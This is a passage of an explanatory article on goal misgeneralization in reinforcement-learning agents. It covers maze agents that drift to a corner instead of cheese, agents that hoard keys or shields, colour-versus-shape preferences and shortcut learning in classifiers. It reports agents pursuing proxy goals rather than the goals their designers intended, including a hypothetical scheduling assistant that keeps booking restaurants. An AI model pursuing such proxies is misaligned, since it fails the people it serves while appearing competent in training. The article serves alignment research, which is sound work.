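It didn't always do so, and to measure how well the edit worked, Mini and colleagues used the probability of walking directly to the target, adjusted for the length of the path:

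$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the correct move at step $i$. The result is a kind of average probability per step. Over all the squares of 13×13 mazes with no cheese in them, it was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At those rates, the chance of walking a ten-step path without one wrong move is about 1.3% and 2.6% respectively, though a mouse that takes a wrong turn can still recover.

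Putting a real piece of cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The researchers infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they didn't find.

The researchers found it harder to steer the mouse to targets far from the route to the top right corner. When they swapped in channel values from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead, even though they had put the signal for cheese into the middle of the network themselves. The duller explanation therefore can't be right in its simple form, in which the signal is missing. A modified form is still possible, in which the later layers never learned to act on signals from unfamiliar parts of the map.

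These channels may not represent a goal. Channel 55 may only record where the cheese is, in which case editing it misinforms the agent without changing what it pursues. The experiments fit that reading as well as they fit the researchers' term "goal representations". On either reading, the network keeps track of the cheese and often acts on that information.

### The corner under the cheese

If the network kept both attractions, weakening one should expose the other. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the starting square. They subtracted the activations without the cheese from those with it to get a "cheese vector". Turner illustrates the arithmetic with an imaginary network that has only two activations. If they are 1 and 3 with the cheese and 0 and 2 without it, the cheese vector is (1, 1). The researchers then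 subtracted the cheese vector from the network's activations at every step as the mouse moved through the maze.

Over 100 mazes, this sharply reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes, the mouse behaved as if the cheese were not there and carried on towards the top right. The effect seems to depend on the cheese's location, since a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

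Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when an open path reached the extreme corner. Turner therefore built a second vector from the difference in activations between a maze with such a path and the same maze without it. Adding this "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, including in mazes where it had previously stopped short. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once. Being able to adjust cheese-seeking and corner-seeking separately would be surprising if they were a single mechanism.

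The evidence for the corner is weaker than for the cheese. Mini and colleagues didn't identify a set of channels for the corner as they did for the cheese. Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go there, and adding the cheese vector did not make this network seek cheese more. Turner wrote that he didn't know why.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a separate study of the 5×5 network, found channels in the last convolutional layer that amount to instructions, such as "go up" (channel 121) and "go right" (channel 73). At decision squares where channel 73 was highly active, the cheese lay to the right in 98% of cases when it was in the training region. When the cheese was outside that region, the mouse still went right in 98% of cases, but the cheese lay to the right in only 33% and the corner in 65%.

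The study then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40% before the edit. These mazes favoured the edit, because a mouse heading for the bottom right seldom needs to go up. Still, the result shows that this channel was leading the mouse away from the cheese. Together with the cheese-tracking channels halfway through the network, it suggests that the network detects the cheese but, in some mazes, its later layers direct the mouse to the corner instead.

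The study's explanation for this mixture, described there as a wild guess, is that the network first learned to go to the corner, then improved by learning to go to the cheese, and training ended before the older tendency had disappeared. One could test this by examining copies of the network saved at different points in training.

### Several attractions in one policy

In the 5×5 network's training, touching the cheese always brought the reward, and the cheese was always in the top right region. Both facts influenced the policy, and the position of the cheese affected which one prevailed in a given maze. This complicates the idea that an agent's goal becomes whatever stayed constant, since this network didn't learn just one constant and ignore the rest.

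Narrow tests of this agent can be misleading. Someone who tested it only with cheese just outside the training region might conclude that it had learned the intended goal, while someone who tested it only with cheese in the far corner of large mazes might conclude that it was indifferent to cheese. Each test would show which attraction was stronger in those mazes, but not that the weaker one was absent.

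Behaviour can still reveal a mixture if the tests are varied enough. The mouse's behaviour in 5,239 mazes pointed to an attraction to both the cheese and the corner before anyone had examined the network's internals. The internal work added evidence that the cheese signal was present even in mazes where the mouse passed the cheese by.

None of this shows that the fixed-corner network had a hidden interest in cheese. Its training never required it to look for the cheese, and no sign of cheese-seeking has turned up in its behaviour. Nor does it overturn the result for CoinRun, where hiding the coin made almost no difference to the agent's reward. It would be a mistake to combine the two maze networks into a single agent that was trained with the cheese in one spot and secretly kept both goals. (Langosco and colleagues did find that a preference for the corner persists when the cheese region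 is larger.)

More recent work suggests that mixtures are common in agents with a varied training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach one object, and 96 of them then trained on a second, which was sometimes the same as the first. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

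Training had never required these agents to choose between objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Instead, they fitted a simple model in which each object has a score and

$$P(\text{A before B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Agents also continued to favour features of the first object after training on the second, even if the second object lacked those features. That makes the wild guess about the 5×5 network more plausible. However, Brown and Young deliberately changed the rewarded object, while the 5×5 network was rewarded only for the cheese throughout training. They also studied only behaviour, so their results can't show how the agents store these preferences.

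The studies of the 5×5 network also don't explain how it weighs the cheese against the corner. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) criticizes a group of interpretability studies, including the one by Mini and colleagues, for identifying which concepts a network represents but not what algorithm it has learned. The paper attempts a fuller account of a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by tracing the network's plans through channels that represent future box movements. In one oversized level, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. When the researchers adjusted the weights so that the plan could spread further, the network solved the level. An equivalent account of the maze network would have to show where the network combines the signals for cheese and corner, and what determines which one it follows.

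Such an account may be harder to obtain for larger systems. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of grid mazes to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They decoded a rough map from its internal activations, with the goal on average less than two squares from its true position. But in preliminary attempts to redirect the model, replacing activations in a single layer had no effect. They had to replace them in all layers at once, whereas the mouse could be steered by changing one number.

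The language model also showed a weak attraction to a useless key, which its success rate alone would not have revealed. When Arghal and colleagues left the key in the maze, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned the common association between keys and progress in games.

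## What stayed constant for the agent that hoarded keys?

In the keys-and-chests game, every key was useful during training. The agent learned to collect keys and kept collecting them in test levels where half were useless. By contrast, the key that Arghal and colleagues left in their mazes opened nothing, so picking it up never helped.

Koch and colleagues built this game from Heist, another Procgen environment. The agent walks through a maze that contains keys and chests. It collects each key it reaches, and the game displays its inventory in the top right corner of the screen. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, but none for collecting keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels reversed that ratio.

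In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory, leaving one or more chests closed. The researchers describe its learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible, "while sometimes visiting chests".

### When another key is worth nothing

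Suppose a level has $k$ keys and $c$ chests, all within reach. Each opening uses up one key, so the agent can open at most $\min(k,c)$ chests. Adding one more key to the level changes that maximum by

$$\min(k+1,\,c)-\min(k,\,c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k<c,\\ 0 & \text{if } k\ge c.\end{cases}$$

In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game as a simpler gridworld, with a more lopsided ratio of keys to chests than the original two to one. Ordinary training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The reward was 1 per chest.

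| | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible reward | 3 | 3 |
| Reward lost if one key is out of reach | 1 | 0 |
| Keys that add nothing | 0 | 7 |
| Chests that stay closed | 7 | 0 |

The reward an agent has earned always equals the number of keys it has collected minus the number it still holds. In the training levels, an agent with a key soon came across a chest, so it rarely held many keys and its reward stayed close to the number of keys it had collected. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that collects every key and opens every chest finishes with 7 unused keys and a reward of only 3.

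Keys were consistently scarce in training, so every key led to a reward, and a policy that treated keys as valuable in themselves did about as well as one that treated them as tools for opening chests.

The arithmetic also explains why the agent collected every key before opening its last chest in the test levels, although it no longer had to. In training, it could earn the full reward only by using every key, so every perfect episode followed that order.

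This kind of hoarding lowers the agent's return only slightly, since a detour of 100 timesteps before the last chest reduces that chest's discounted value by just under 10%. Chasing the icons lowers the return far more, because the agent never opens the remaining chests.

### How much of this is hoarding?

Koch and colleagues describe what the agent did but don't report how many surplus keys it collected or how often it chased the icons. The only measurement they report is average reward, which was much lower in the test levels than in training. Hoarding could explain that drop, but so could chasing the icons or difficulty finding chests once they were rare.

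A comparison like the blind player in CoinRun would help here, because an agent with no preference for keys over chests would still collect many keys in a maze full of them, and would look like a hoarder most of the time. For example, a player in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests might pick each object at random from those it can use, which means any key, or any chest if the player has a key. On average, this player collects 7.9 keys before opening the last chest, and it collects all ten in about 26% of levels.

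The trained agent seems to have gone further than that, since it routinely made detours to get every key. But "routinely" could cover a wide range of rates, and a count would make a stronger case for a real preference. The agent could also be compared with two hand-written players, one that collects keys as fast as possible and one that opens chests as fast as possible, to see which it resembles more. The 2025 gridworld experiment measured the average number of keys in the inventory, which also suggested over-collection when training levels with surplus keys were rare.

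The icons are the most striking evidence that pictures of keys attracted the agent. They weren't in the maze, and they stood for keys that it already had. In training, the inventory would seldom have held more than a key or two, because chests were everywhere, so a long display of icons was probably unfamiliar. (In the gridworld version, the inventory has its own layer of the observation, separate from the keys in the maze, which makes this confusion less likely.)

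Chasing icons is a poor example of goal misgeneralization. An agent that competently pursued keys would go to keys it could pick up, but this one spent the rest of the episode chasing icons it could not pick up, and achieved neither the intended goal nor the proxy. That part of its behaviour looks more like a capability failure under the definitions of both Koch and colleagues and Shah and colleagues.

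### A weaker case than CoinRun

Keys and chests is a weaker example than CoinRun of an agent keeping a feature that stayed constant in training. In CoinRun, a policy that always headed for the end wall would have earned the full reward in training. No object or place in the key maze predicted reward that well. A policy that headed only for keys would have opened just the chests that happened to lie on its way, so policies with some attraction to chests earned more reward even in training.

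For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest modeling the proxy goal as a reward of $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1, rather than as a reward for keys alone. An agent with a small $\eta$ makes long detours for keys, and one with $\eta$ close to 1 behaves almost as intended. They call the levels with 3 keys and 10 chests only "approximately" non-distinguishing, because an agent pursuing this proxy would tend to collect keys somewhat earlier than is best, and discounting would slightly reduce its reward.

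This case also fits poorly with the literal claim that an agent learns to pursue whatever stayed constant in training. The scarcity of keys stayed constant, but the agent pursued the keys themselves, which were worth collecting as long as they were scarce.

Constancy in training can't by itself explain why the agent overvalued keys, even if the constant feature is taken to be the value of a key. Each key added one to the possible reward in every training level, but opening a chest, which keys were a means to, also brought a reward of one in every training level and continued to do so in the test.

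This game also differs from CoinRun, where the wall had nothing to do with why the agent received its reward. Here, keys opened chests in the test levels as much as in training. The agent had learned something true about keys but not when to stop collecting them, which is why Barnett's comparison with the human craving for calories suits this game better than the other two.

### Were keys scarce, or just frequent?

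In the published version of their paper, Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because key collection happens more often in training than chest opening but is still correlated with it.

Frequent events can affect what an algorithm like PPO learns even if they bring no reward. Once the critic has learned that a chest usually opens soon after the agent finds a key, its estimate of future reward rises when the agent picks up a key. The actions that led to the key then get a positive advantage before the agent reaches a chest.

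It isn't clear that the agent collected keys much more often than rewards. It could open at most one chest per key, but once skilled, it used almost every key in the training levels, so it collected keys and rewards about equally often. Any large gap must have come early in training, when the agent still picked up keys and failed to bring them to a chest. Chests were plentiful, so even that gap may have been modest.

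Scarcity and frequency are compatible explanations because they account for different things. Scarcity explains why training never penalized collecting every key, while frequency might explain why the network learned a general attraction to keys instead of a rule that compares the number of keys it holds with the number of chests left. If keys had not been scarce, that attraction would have reduced reward during training, and the algorithm would have tended to weaken it.

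An experiment could separate the scarcity and frequency explanations by letting each key open three chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, every key would still be worth collecting, but rewards would outnumber key pick-ups by three to one. If the agent still hoarded keys in levels where they were plentiful, the frequency explanation would be much weaker. If the agent no longer hoarded them, scarcity alone would not have been enough to cause the hoarding.

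### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues measured a similar mistake more carefully in a game called Monster Gridworld. The agent moves on a 14×14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Each apple is worth 1 point. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 point if it collides with one while it has no shield. If it has a shield, it loses nothing, and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent can carry up to ten shields.

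Shields work against monsters roughly as keys work on chests. Five shields are enough to destroy all five monsters, and after that shields are worthless. The best policy is therefore to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

The researchers trained ten agents on each of three episode lengths: 25, 100 and 200 steps. For each length, they discarded the best and worst agents and tested each of the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes spends nearly all of its training in conditions where shields are useful.

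In the long episodes, the agents trained on 25 steps often kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, so they collected more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random, which suggests that they were no longer seeking shields.

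The agent caused this distribution shift itself by being good at destroying monsters. The designers let the game run longer in testing than in training, but they didn't move any objects or change any ratios.

Unlike the keys-and-chests agent, this agent had training data that could have corrected it. It received reward for eating apples but never for picking up shields, and it occasionally saw a grid without monsters. A perfect learner would have worked out the intended goal from this, but a policy that always preferred shields lost very little reward. As a made-up example, suppose this preference loses the agent a tenth of an apple on every step without monsters. If 2% of training steps have no monsters, the average loss is 0.002 apples per step. If half have none, it is 0.05, or 25 times as much.

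More training of the same kind would probably not have helped. Each agent trained for at least three billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving. If just 1% of those steps were free of monsters, the agent saw at least 30 million monster-free steps. That was plenty of evidence, but those steps contributed too small a share of the score to matter much.

The agents trained on 25 steps learned a mixed goal. The researchers describe a spectrum of possible goals, from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present, and place these agents somewhere in the middle. On their page of example videos, Shah and colleagues say these agents do not switch "completely" to apples. The agents did change their behaviour when the monsters disappeared, but not by enough. Their goal, like that of the maze agent trained with cheese in a 5×5 region, can't be described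 by naming one object.

Longer training episodes give the agent more experience of playing without monsters and of playing past step 25, and either could explain the improvement. A test that started with an empty grid and lasted only 25 steps would distinguish between these explanations. If the agent still went for shields, the unfamiliar episode length could not be the cause.

### A forest that seemed inexhaustible

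In a related experiment, Shah and colleagues let the agent keep learning after circumstances changed. Their Tree Gridworld has up to ten trees, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. New trees grow faster when more trees are standing. By their formula, the chance of a new tree per step is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none.

At first the agent chopped so clumsily that there were usually ten trees. Chopping more always brought more reward, so nothing in its experience distinguished chopping as fast as possible from chopping at a sustainable rate. As it became more skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and then got almost no reward for a long period. After that, it learned to chop only when seven or more trees remained.

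The forest had stayed plentiful only because the tree-chopping agent was bad at chopping. Further training in the new conditions replaced the habit it had formed in that forest. When the lowest growth rate was set to zero, however, the agent still drove the trees to extinction and then had nothing left to learn from. The keys-and-chests agent could not replace its habit through further training, because its weights were fixed before it met a surplus of keys.

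Shah and colleagues also imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when a user called Alice usually met friends in restaurants. The assistant might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings the way Alice prefers, and it might keep doing so after the pandemic began. A restaurant is a means to seeing friends, as a key is a means to opening a chest, and it worked well while there was no pandemic. The designers of all these games knew in advance which circumstance mattered, but few designers of such an assistant would have thought to list the absence of a pandemic among the features of their training data.

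## When several features are equally constant, which one does the agent keep?

In CoinRun, the coin and the wall were both constant, but the coin was a small object and the wall was a place at the end of every route. Langosco and colleagues built a second maze game in which location could not favour either feature. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also placed at random. The agent could no longer reach an object that matched the original in both colour and shape.

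The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it pursued the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. The margin of error is about six percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the preference.

If the designers wanted the agent to collect lines, its preference for yellow objects is a mistake, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. Designers who wanted it to collect yellow objects would have used the same mazes and reward, and they would have considered the resulting agent a success.

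The experiment shows only which of two equally good features this network used. Colour may be easier for networks than shape in general, which would fit Langosco and colleagues' expectation that agents learn proxies built on features that are simpler or that the network's inductive bias favours. But one pair of objects is weak evidence for a general preference, and this pair turned out to have problems of its own.

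### The red line was often invisible

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, started from the original code and examined the images the agent received. The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 for the agent, which leaves each square of the maze two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Objects that remained visible were only one to four coloured pixels, too few to show much of their shape.

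An agent can't reject a red line it can't see, so the 89% is weaker evidence for a colour preference than it looks. The same shrinking often hid the yellow line during training, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned a search routine to find it, such as following the left wall.

They built a fairer version with pure colours and mazes of 5×5 squares. The mazes had no dead ends, so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other, and reaching either object ended the episode. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

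The first agent behaved like the original and preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The researchers then trained 100 agents the same way, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so it was easy to see which agents had kept their skills. An agent heading for one object accidentally steps on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated 80% as a full preference.

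Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how a network receives colour. An image arrives as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue light. A yellow object is bright in both the red and green channels, so a network can learn to find it through either channel.

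| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | bright | bright |
| Yellow gem | bright | bright |
| Red line | bright | dark |
| Green line | dark | bright |

Suppose an agent relies on the green channel. A red line is barely visible in that channel, so the agent goes to the yellow gem, and an observer concludes that it prefers yellow. If the line is green instead, the line and the gem are equally bright in that channel. If the agent now chooses the line, shape must also affect its choice. An agent that relies on the red channel would show the reverse pattern.

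Langosco and colleagues reported that their agents behaved consistently across seeds. On this account, the agents may have differed in which channel they used, and a test with a red line was a poor way to detect this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the background pictures made the red-line result lopsided, because their colours make objects easier to see in some channels than in others. They trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When those agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference.

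The channel doesn't explain everything. If it did, an agent's choice between red and green lines would closely predict its choice between a yellow gem and a red line, but one preference accounts for only 56% of the variation in the other. One agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems, as though it tracked shape first and colour second.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears only in the red channel, so the agents had no choice of which channel to use, and the researchers expected no misgeneralization. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly between the two. The researchers say they can't explain this.

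### One agent in 512

White is bright in all three channels, so a network has more ways to detect it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. They then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects.

Only one skilled agent out of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. In that pair the gem has the trained colour and the line has the trained shape, so this agent made the same kind of choice that most agents had made between a yellow gem and a red line. If agents respond to individual colour channels, it makes sense that this preference was rare, because a yellow line still appears in two of the three channels in which the white line appeared. Two other agents had no preference between the original white line and a yellow one, as if the blue channel made no difference to them.

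A search through 512 agents will turn up some oddities by chance, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one apparent oddity as a statistical artefact. A strong preference measured over 1,000 levels is harder to dismiss, so a description of what one trained network kept may be false of another network trained the same way. They add that nobody could afford to repeat the training of a frontier AI model hundreds of times to look for such outliers.

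Image classifiers vary in a similar way. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks that classified images about equally well and differed only in their random seed. The strength of their bias toward shape over colour varied greatly between networks and even fluctuated within a single network during training.

### Red kept, red neglected

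A study with many different goals, such as the one by Brown and Young, makes it easier to separate chance from general tendencies. They added 190 agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze to their original 108, and each agent spent 100 episodes on each of the 276 test pairs. Their predictive model covers all 298 agents. Its average success rate of 89.73% in predicting their choices excludes pairs in which the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points.

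The most direct evidence on constant features comes from the twelve agents that each trained on a single object, whose colour and shape stayed the same throughout training. On average, shape influenced their later choices more than colour did. Among the individual shapes and colours, the cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest. Black was also the colour of the maze walls, and agents trained on black objects mostly chose by shape.

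The average does not describe every agent. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. The agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and was only weakly attracted to diamonds. Red was equally constant for both agents and brought both the same reward, but its influence depended on the shape it was paired with.

### How an early goal crowds out a later one

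Brown and Young describe this competition with a formula in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its value until it reaches a target, and more salient features get a larger share of the increase.

Let $\phi$ be a list with a 1 for each feature the rewarded object has and a 0 for each one it lacks. Let $w$ be a short list of hidden numbers that training changes, and let $S$ be a table of saliences that stays fixed. The object's value is then $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The model raises the probability $\sigma(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$ that the agent reaches the object, and a bonus for randomness stops the value from growing for ever. Each step of training changes $w$ in proportion to

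$$\Big(1-\frac{v}{v^*}\Big)\,\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,S^{\top}\phi,$$

where $v^*$ is the target. The last factor gives the direction of the step, and it is the same at every step. The first factor shrinks to zero as $v$ approaches $v^*$. So $w$ moves along a straight line and stops where the object's value equals the target:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{v^*-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi.$$

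Geometrically, this projects $w$ onto the set of points where the object has its target value. The top of the fraction is the shortfall, which is how far the object's value still has to rise. If each feature $i$ has its own salience $s_i$ and doesn't affect the others, the formula reduces to

$$\text{gain of feature } i=\frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\times\text{shortfall},$$

with the sum taken over the features of the rewarded object.

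In this example, every colour has a salience of 1, every shape has a salience of 2, the target is 1, and values start at zero. When the agent trains on a red cross, red and cross share the shortfall of 1 in proportion to their squared saliences. Since $1^2+2^2=5$, red gets 1/5 and cross gets 4/5. If the same agent then trains on a blue cross, the cross already supplies 4/5 of the target, so the shortfall is only 1/5. Blue gets a fifth of that, or 1/25, compared with 1/5 if the agent had trained only on the blue cross.

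| Training | Value of red | Value of blue | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 |
| Blue cross | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 1/5 | 1/25 | 24/25 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 1/25 | 1/5 | 24/25 |

Red keeps its value in the third row because no red object appears in the second stage, so nothing lowers it. A red cross is worth 29/25 to that agent and a blue cross is worth 1, so in this example the agent prefers the object it trained on first to the one it trained on last.

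Brown and Young's agents showed the same kind of crowding out. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up with a stronger attraction to red, and with a much weaker attraction to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. An existing attraction to red was thus enough to weaken the attraction to the cross shape, the most salient feature in the study. When an agent's two goals had no feature in common, their order made little difference. The simplified formula implies this too, since the first goal then doesn't reduce the shortfall for the second.

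Animals show a similar effect, which psychologists call blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which accounts for blocking.

The saliences in the real model also let features influence one another. With the fitted table and starting values of zero, I get an object's value split as follows.

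| Trained on | Share of the colour | Share of the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33% | 67% |
| Red diamond | 56% | 44% |
| Black cross | 13% | 87% |

The full model has 57 adjustable parameters, which all 298 agents share. It correctly predicts which object an agent prefers in 87.71% of the pairs that are not near-ties. Accuracy falls to 77.28% when the model uses only the last stage of training, so earlier goals clearly affect what agents prefer. When the model uses both stages but ignores their order, accuracy is 87.10%. Order therefore matters much less over the whole data set than it does in the pairs of goals that share a feature.

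Each agent had only one random seed. Given the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the behaviour of any single agent, including the two trained on the red cross and the red diamond, is weak evidence, and the averages over many agents are more reliable.

### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

Brown and Young drew each object on a 16×16-pixel square, whereas objects in the original yellow-line maze were two or three pixels across. The larger size probably favored shape, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line in the simplified 5×5 maze, where each square was about 13 pixels across.

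The colours themselves probably matter more. A red line on a black background is invisible in the green channel, so changing the colour can make the shape disappear too. Brown and Young used black as a goal colour, so the floor of their mazes can't have been black. If it was light, red and blue objects would both appear as dark shapes in the green channel, and an agent could recognize a cross there whatever its colour.

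The conclusion that shape beats colour also depends on which shapes Brown and Young tested. They estimate that the cross, the ring and the plus are more salient than red or blue, but that the diamond is less salient than either, so a different set of objects might have reversed the result.

Brown and Young attribute the result to the inductive bias of convolutional networks. They cite Ritter and colleagues in support, who tested a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network matched objects by shape rather than colour 68% of the time on one set of test images and 97% on another.

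Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, dispute that convolution is the cause. Their reinforcement learning agent also had a convolutional network. It saw two objects in a simulated room, received a single word, and earned a reward for bumping into the object the word described. Some words were ambiguous. "Dax", for instance, always referred to a black pencil, and the agent never saw black things or pencils in any other context. In the test, the agent received "dax" and had to choose between, say, a blue pencil and a black fork.

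The ambiguous words worked the same way in all three cases, but whether the agent kept colour or shape from them depended on the other words it had learned. It chose colour after learning eight colour words, and also after learning eight colour words and eight shape words. It showed a notable preference for shape only after learning 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suspect that ImageNet produces a shape bias because far more of its categories depend on shape than on colour.

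That doesn't explain Brown and Young's result, because their agents began with random weights and had no vocabulary, so neither ImageNet nor other words could have tilted them towards shape. Classifiers that start from random weights tend to prefer colour to shape. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three types of network on images in which colour, shape, size and orientation each indicated the right answer. All three preferred colour by far, and the ranking of cues hardly changed over ten random starts. Training agents on yellow lines and on red crosses in the same maze, with the same floor and object size, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the pictures.

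### Why the easy feature shuts out the others

Researchers who study image classifiers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the labels in training but fails elsewhere. Their experiments take less compute than training agents, and they offer an explanation of how a classifier comes to rely on one feature and ignore another.

The advantage can exist before training begins. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tried to decode colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these features both predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. In some layers, the less favoured feature was even harder to decode than it had been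 before training. Something similar may have happened to the coin in CoinRun, which Trinh and colleagues could barely detect in the later layers of their agent.

The main proposed mechanism is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). A classifier learns from its errors. With the usual loss function for two classes, the strength of the correction from one training example is

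$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

where $m$ measures how confidently the network already gives the right answer. For an undecided network $m$ is 0 and the strength is 0.5. Once an easy feature has brought $m$ up to 5, the strength is about 0.007, some 75 times weaker. The harder feature may be just as predictive, but by then there is hardly any error left from which to learn it.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with points on a plane that belong to two classes. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learns to use both horizontal and vertical position. When the points shift slightly so that a straight line can separate the classes, the network relies on horizontal position alone, even with longer training or any of several standard remedies. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two linked features, that strengthening the stronger feature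 reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

These results are for classifiers, and applying them to PPO requires a further argument. In PPO, the correction depends on the advantage, which stays small once an agent reliably reaches the yellow line, so the agent gets little training signal for learning a second way to recognize the line. The best evidence that this happens in reinforcement learning is the crowding out that Brown and Young measured, which they also compare to the behavior of classifiers.

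A network can rely more on an easier feature than on a more reliable one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They generated images of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the right class 90% of the time. A standard image network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. When they made the larger shape somewhat less predictive than the smaller one, the network still relied too heavily on the larger shape, which had the greater influence. This suggests that constancy alone doesn't decide what a network keeps.

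A feature's availability and its correlation with the correct label aren't fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available as that correlation increases.

### Simple goals, or goals learned first?

Simplicity can explain the same preferences without reference to speed. In *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, two summer school participants guess that training tends to select the simplest goal that succeeds. They argue that a simple goal leaves more of the network's weights free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce it. Similarly, a search in three-dimensional space is more likely to run into a surface than a line.

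Scimeca and colleagues found that the cues classifiers preferred had shorter descriptions, and that solutions using those cues took up a much larger part of the space of possible weights.

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add an account of when more data helps. They compare a network to a program that compresses its training data, with a total cost of

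$$\text{bits to describe the rule}+\text{bits to correct its errors}.$$

Suppose a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but needs 0.1 fewer bits per training example to correct its errors. After 10,000 examples, the complex rule gives the shorter total description. If the shortcut never fails in training, the complex rule saves no correction bits, so its total stays longer however much data is added. This is consistent with the CoinRun agents that still ran past the coin after training on a thousand times as many levels.

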